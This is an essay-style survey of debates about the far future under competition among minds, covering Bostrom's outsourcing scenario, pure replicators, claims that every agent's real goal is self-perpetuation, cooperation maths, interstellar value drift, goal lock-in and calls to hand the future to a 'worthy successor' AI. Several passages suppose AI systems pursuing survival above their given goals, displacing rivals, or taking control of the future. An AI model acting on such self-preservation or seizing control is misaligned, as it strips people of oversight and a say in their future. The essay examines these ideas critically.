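In the discussion of the talk, one commenter estimated about an 80% chance that defence is easier than attack in space, and inferred that ignoring locusts would lose only about 20% of the future's expected value. Carlsmith had already said he was surprised by how confident people are about this. Since nobody has fought a war between stars, 80% seems too high, so the estimate isn't very reassuring.

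### Bostrom's outsourcers and drudges

Bostrom's 2004 paper describes a scenario in which people upload their minds to computers, then start to hire specialised programs to do their arithmetic, choose their words and make their decisions. Those who insist on thinking for themselves gradually lose out to more efficient competitors. The result could be a society much richer and more complicated than ours in which nobody is conscious.

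In the other scenario, the workers are still conscious but do nothing except dull, repetitive work to improve the eighth decimal place of some economic measure. Humour, dancing and friendship helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, but they may not help software do the same.

Some play might survive as a way of showing off, like a peacock's tail. Bostrom is sceptical, because uploaded minds can copy themselves without attracting a mate. They could also hire an auditor to inspect their abilities directly, instead of relying on displays to prove them.

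Bostrom claims only that we have no strong reason to assume evolution will lead to a good outcome, not that either scenario is likely. He also rejects the idea that the winners would deserve to win because they were fitter. A plague that killed all mammals would have proved fitter than they were, but its success would not be good.

He doubts we could prevent every dangerous kind of agent from arising. Error correction can stop random changes to a program, but a mind can also change by growing up, learning or combining its parts in new ways. He suggests changing the incentives instead, for example by taxing outsourcing and subsidising minds that enjoy their lives. In the growth-rate example, a tax that reduced the first lineage's growth from 10% to 9.9% would keep the two lineages level.

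A country that did this on its own would fall behind countries that did not. Bostrom therefore concludes that only a singleton could control evolution, though the singleton might otherwise leave people alone. Alternatively, some agents that enjoy their lives might end up on the winning side of a war between shifting coalitions, protected by allies that had permanently committed themselves to the alliance.

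### Pure replicators and minds that value experience

A pure replicator is an agent or pattern that makes copies of itself and serves no other end. Genes are the usual example. In *The Universal Plot* (2017), an essay for the Qualia Research Institute, Gómez-Emilsson applies the term to minds that do not care how good or bad any experience feels, including their own. He contrasts them with minds that value conscious experience, and thinks ethics should focus on the conflict between the two.

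Suppose a mind needs to run a calculation and can choose between two systems:

| | Efficiency | How the system feels | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 100 | −5 | 95 |
| System B | 99 | 5 | 104 |

A pure replicator chooses A and so does slightly more with the same energy than a mind that cares equally about efficiency and feeling, which chooses B. Gómez-Emilsson expects such advantages to leave only pure replicators in the long run, unless caring about experience somehow helps a mind reproduce or a singleton forms early.

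That future could be happy or miserable, depending on which systems were most efficient. If happy systems were the most efficient at every task, pure replicators would create enormous amounts of happiness without caring about it, and if suffering systems were, they would create just as much suffering. Gómez-Emilsson thinks it more likely that happiness and suffering would each be useful for some tasks, though the most efficient systems might feel nothing.

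He assumes that we could in principle measure how good an experience feels, which he admits is highly controversial. But the worry holds without precise numbers, as long as a system that suffers is sometimes cheaper to run than one that does not. Factory farms suggest that this can happen.

### Whether self-perpetuation is the only goal

Some writers claim that every agent is already fundamentally a replicator. Freestone argues in *There is only one goal or drive* (2023) that a paperclip maximizer has to keep itself going before it can make any paperclips. He concludes that its real goal is self-perpetuation, and that it will make paperclips only if doing so helps it last. *Natural selection defeats the orthogonality thesis* similarly holds that every agent has a single "super goal", to exist.

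Freestone's main example is a bacterium that lives inside the Hawaiian bobtail squid. It gives off a chemical signal and glows only when the signal is concentrated enough to indicate that many others are nearby, which means it is probably inside the squid. The glow hides the squid from predators below by matching the light of the night sky, and the squid feeds the bacteria sugar. Freestone thinks it would be backward to treat survival as a by-product of glowing.

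He admits that his basic principle, that whatever fails to perpetuate itself tends to disappear, is a tautology. It is true, but it is about what will remain, not what anything wants. A granite cliff can outlast every animal that lived on it without wanting to. An agent may also need to survive to pursue its goal without survival being the goal, just as a violinist needs to breathe in order to play.

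Freestone also gives examples that count against his claim. Predators sometimes starve because they have eaten too many of their prey, and he imagines an AI system that puts all its resources into a doomed project and then shuts down. A paperclip maximizer might finish its work by turning itself into paperclips. These agents pursue something other than survival, even if they don't last long.

The claim is more plausible as a forecast. One commenter imagines several superintelligences that make paperclips, until an error makes one of them care only about existing. Because it uses no resources on paperclips, it gradually displaces the others. The commenter compares giving an AI system a goal to balancing a pencil on its point, since something will eventually tip it over.

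For this to happen, the error has to occur, and the mutant has to gain a real advantage from it. Good error correction makes the error unlikely. A real advantage is also unlikely, because the other maximizers can postpone making paperclips too. They would also have good reason to destroy the mutant while they still outnumbered it.

### Why rivals might cooperate

Competition does not always lead to a single kind of winner. Millidge points out that plankton compete fiercely in a largely uniform ocean, yet a great many species coexist. When one species becomes common, others evolve to exploit its weaknesses, which reduces its advantage.

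Millidge also thinks competition produced many of the values people worry about losing. Friendship helps animals that can return favours, and anger deters cheats. Suppose two agents each get 3 points for cooperating. If one betrays the other, the traitor gets 5 and the victim gets 0, and if both betray each other they get 1 each. An agent plays against a partner who will never cooperate again after a betrayal. If p is the chance of another round each time, its expected totals are:

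- 3/(1 − p) for always cooperating
- 5 + p/(1 − p) for always betraying

Cooperating is better than defecting if p, the chance of another round, is more than 1/2. At 90%, cooperating earns 30 points and defecting earns 14. Agents that live for a very long time and remember everything might therefore cooperate much more than humans do.

But this gives them no reason to be kind to anyone who cannot retaliate. A strong agent that can take 5 points from a helpless one every round does better by taking them. Millidge accepts that values like ours need conditions such as roughly equal power, communication and good memories. If AI systems could read each other's minds or merge, they might cooperate perfectly without developing anything like honesty or trust.

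A commenter objected that the resulting coalitions might not include humans or any other conscious beings. Companies, for example, have reputations and keep agreements, but the commenter does not care about them for their own sake and thinks a world containing only companies would be dead. Competition may well preserve cooperation but lose what makes it valuable to us.

### Drift between the stars

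A singleton could end up with rivals by spreading out. If it sends a probe to a star 1,000 light-years away and then asks the probe a question, the answer will take 2,000 years to arrive. If the mind on the probe thinks a thousand times as fast as a human, it will do the equivalent of two million years of human thinking in that time.

According to *On Value Drift*, a post on Hanson's blog, human values have changed over history much like a random walk, with no obvious limit on how far they can go. In a random walk, the typical distance from the start grows with the square root of the number of steps, so 10,000 steps lead about ten times as far as 100. If the values of two colonies drift independently, they will typically end up about 1.4 times as far from each other as from those of their common ancestor.

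Millidge expects goal drift to limit how far any agent can extend its control, because there is no point in sending out a probe that will stop sharing the agent's goal. That may be too strong, since a probe with a 30% chance of drifting still has a 70% chance of making paperclips. A paperclip maximizer should therefore send it unless probes that drift would do too much damage.

How much drift matters also depends on the goal. An agent that wants intelligence to grow might not mind what its distant descendants think about, as long as they keep getting smarter. Someone who wants later minds to share our values might accept strange new kinds of music but not a loss of kindness.

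Independent colonies would also be dangerous to one another. Stone (2025), in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, worries about disasters that could destroy a galaxy, such as self-replicating machines or vacuum decay, a change in the state of empty space that would destroy everything it reached. If a million inhabited star systems each had a one-in-a-billion chance per century of starting such a disaster, the chance of at least one doing so would be about 0.1% per century and about 63% over 100,000 years. Stone concludes that a galactic civilisation would need extremely widespread and effective government.

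### Locking in a goal

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in 2022 that advanced AI could make it possible to preserve a detailed set of goals perfectly and to build institutions that pursued them for millions or even trillions of years. Exact copies of an AI's software could keep its goals from changing the way a regime's goals can when a dictator dies and a successor with different ideas takes over.

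Suppose a system stores five copies of its goal, and each copy has a one-in-a-million chance per year of getting a particular bit wrong. If the system compares the copies every year and resets them all to the majority value, the bit changes permanently only if at least three copies get it wrong in the same year. The chance of that is about 10⁻¹⁷ per year if the errors are independent, which they would not be if an enemy rewrote all five copies at once.

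Keeping the wording of a goal is also easier than keeping its meaning. All five copies could contain the word "diamond" and still leave it unclear whether diamond made of carbon-14 counts. A lineage might store its founders' minds and wake them to answer such questions, but the founders might disagree or have no opinion.

*Until the stars burn out* points out that a locked-in state could also end because the AI system maintaining it values it only as a means to something else. Such a system may become more willing to end the state as it gets smarter, just as people may give up factory farming once they have a better way to produce meat. Still, a lock-in expected to last 100 billion years would last about seven times as long as the universe has existed.

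Bostrom and Carlsmith both see danger in preventing change. Bostrom says that a completely static society, with no experiments or reorganisation, would be undesirable in itself. Carlsmith fears that attempts to control competition could lead to totalitarian rule or an end to learning, but he still thinks the best futures would require considerable limits on agents with locust-like values. A rule against building such agents would leave far more room for change than a rule that fixed everyone's goals.

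### Successors that some people would welcome

Daniel Faggella, who hosts the interview series *The Trajectory*, wants people to aim for a "worthy successor", a mind so capable and morally valuable that we would want it, rather than humanity, to decide the future. He hopes it would be conscious and keep developing new powers and discovering new kinds of value. Carlsmith appeared on the series in November 2025, in an episode titled "A wiser, AI-powered civilization is the 'successor'".

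In his talk that July, Carlsmith tried to make the best case for a future shaped by competition. Agents that wanted only to grow would still have to be highly intelligent and build spaceships, and they might keep adapting like the species in a forest. If any mind that can reflect on itself is conscious, many of them would be conscious too. He compared such a future to nature, which some people love and others think contains far too much suffering.

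Carlsmith does not think growth or power is good for its own sake, and he doubts that they would always bring the things we value. He does not find missiles very beautiful, for example, although some people see beauty in whatever works well, and a gazelle may support their view. He thinks a world of unlimited competition could plausibly be so bad that we should not just let it happen.

Faggella wants the successor to be conscious and morally valuable as well as to grow. Lumpenspace hopes for thought, understanding and beauty, and Pressman's one-in-three estimate was for successors that were conscious and cared about each other. Anyone who sets conditions like these needs a way to check that a successor meets them before handing over control, because a mind that met none of them could still build spaceships and fill the galaxy.
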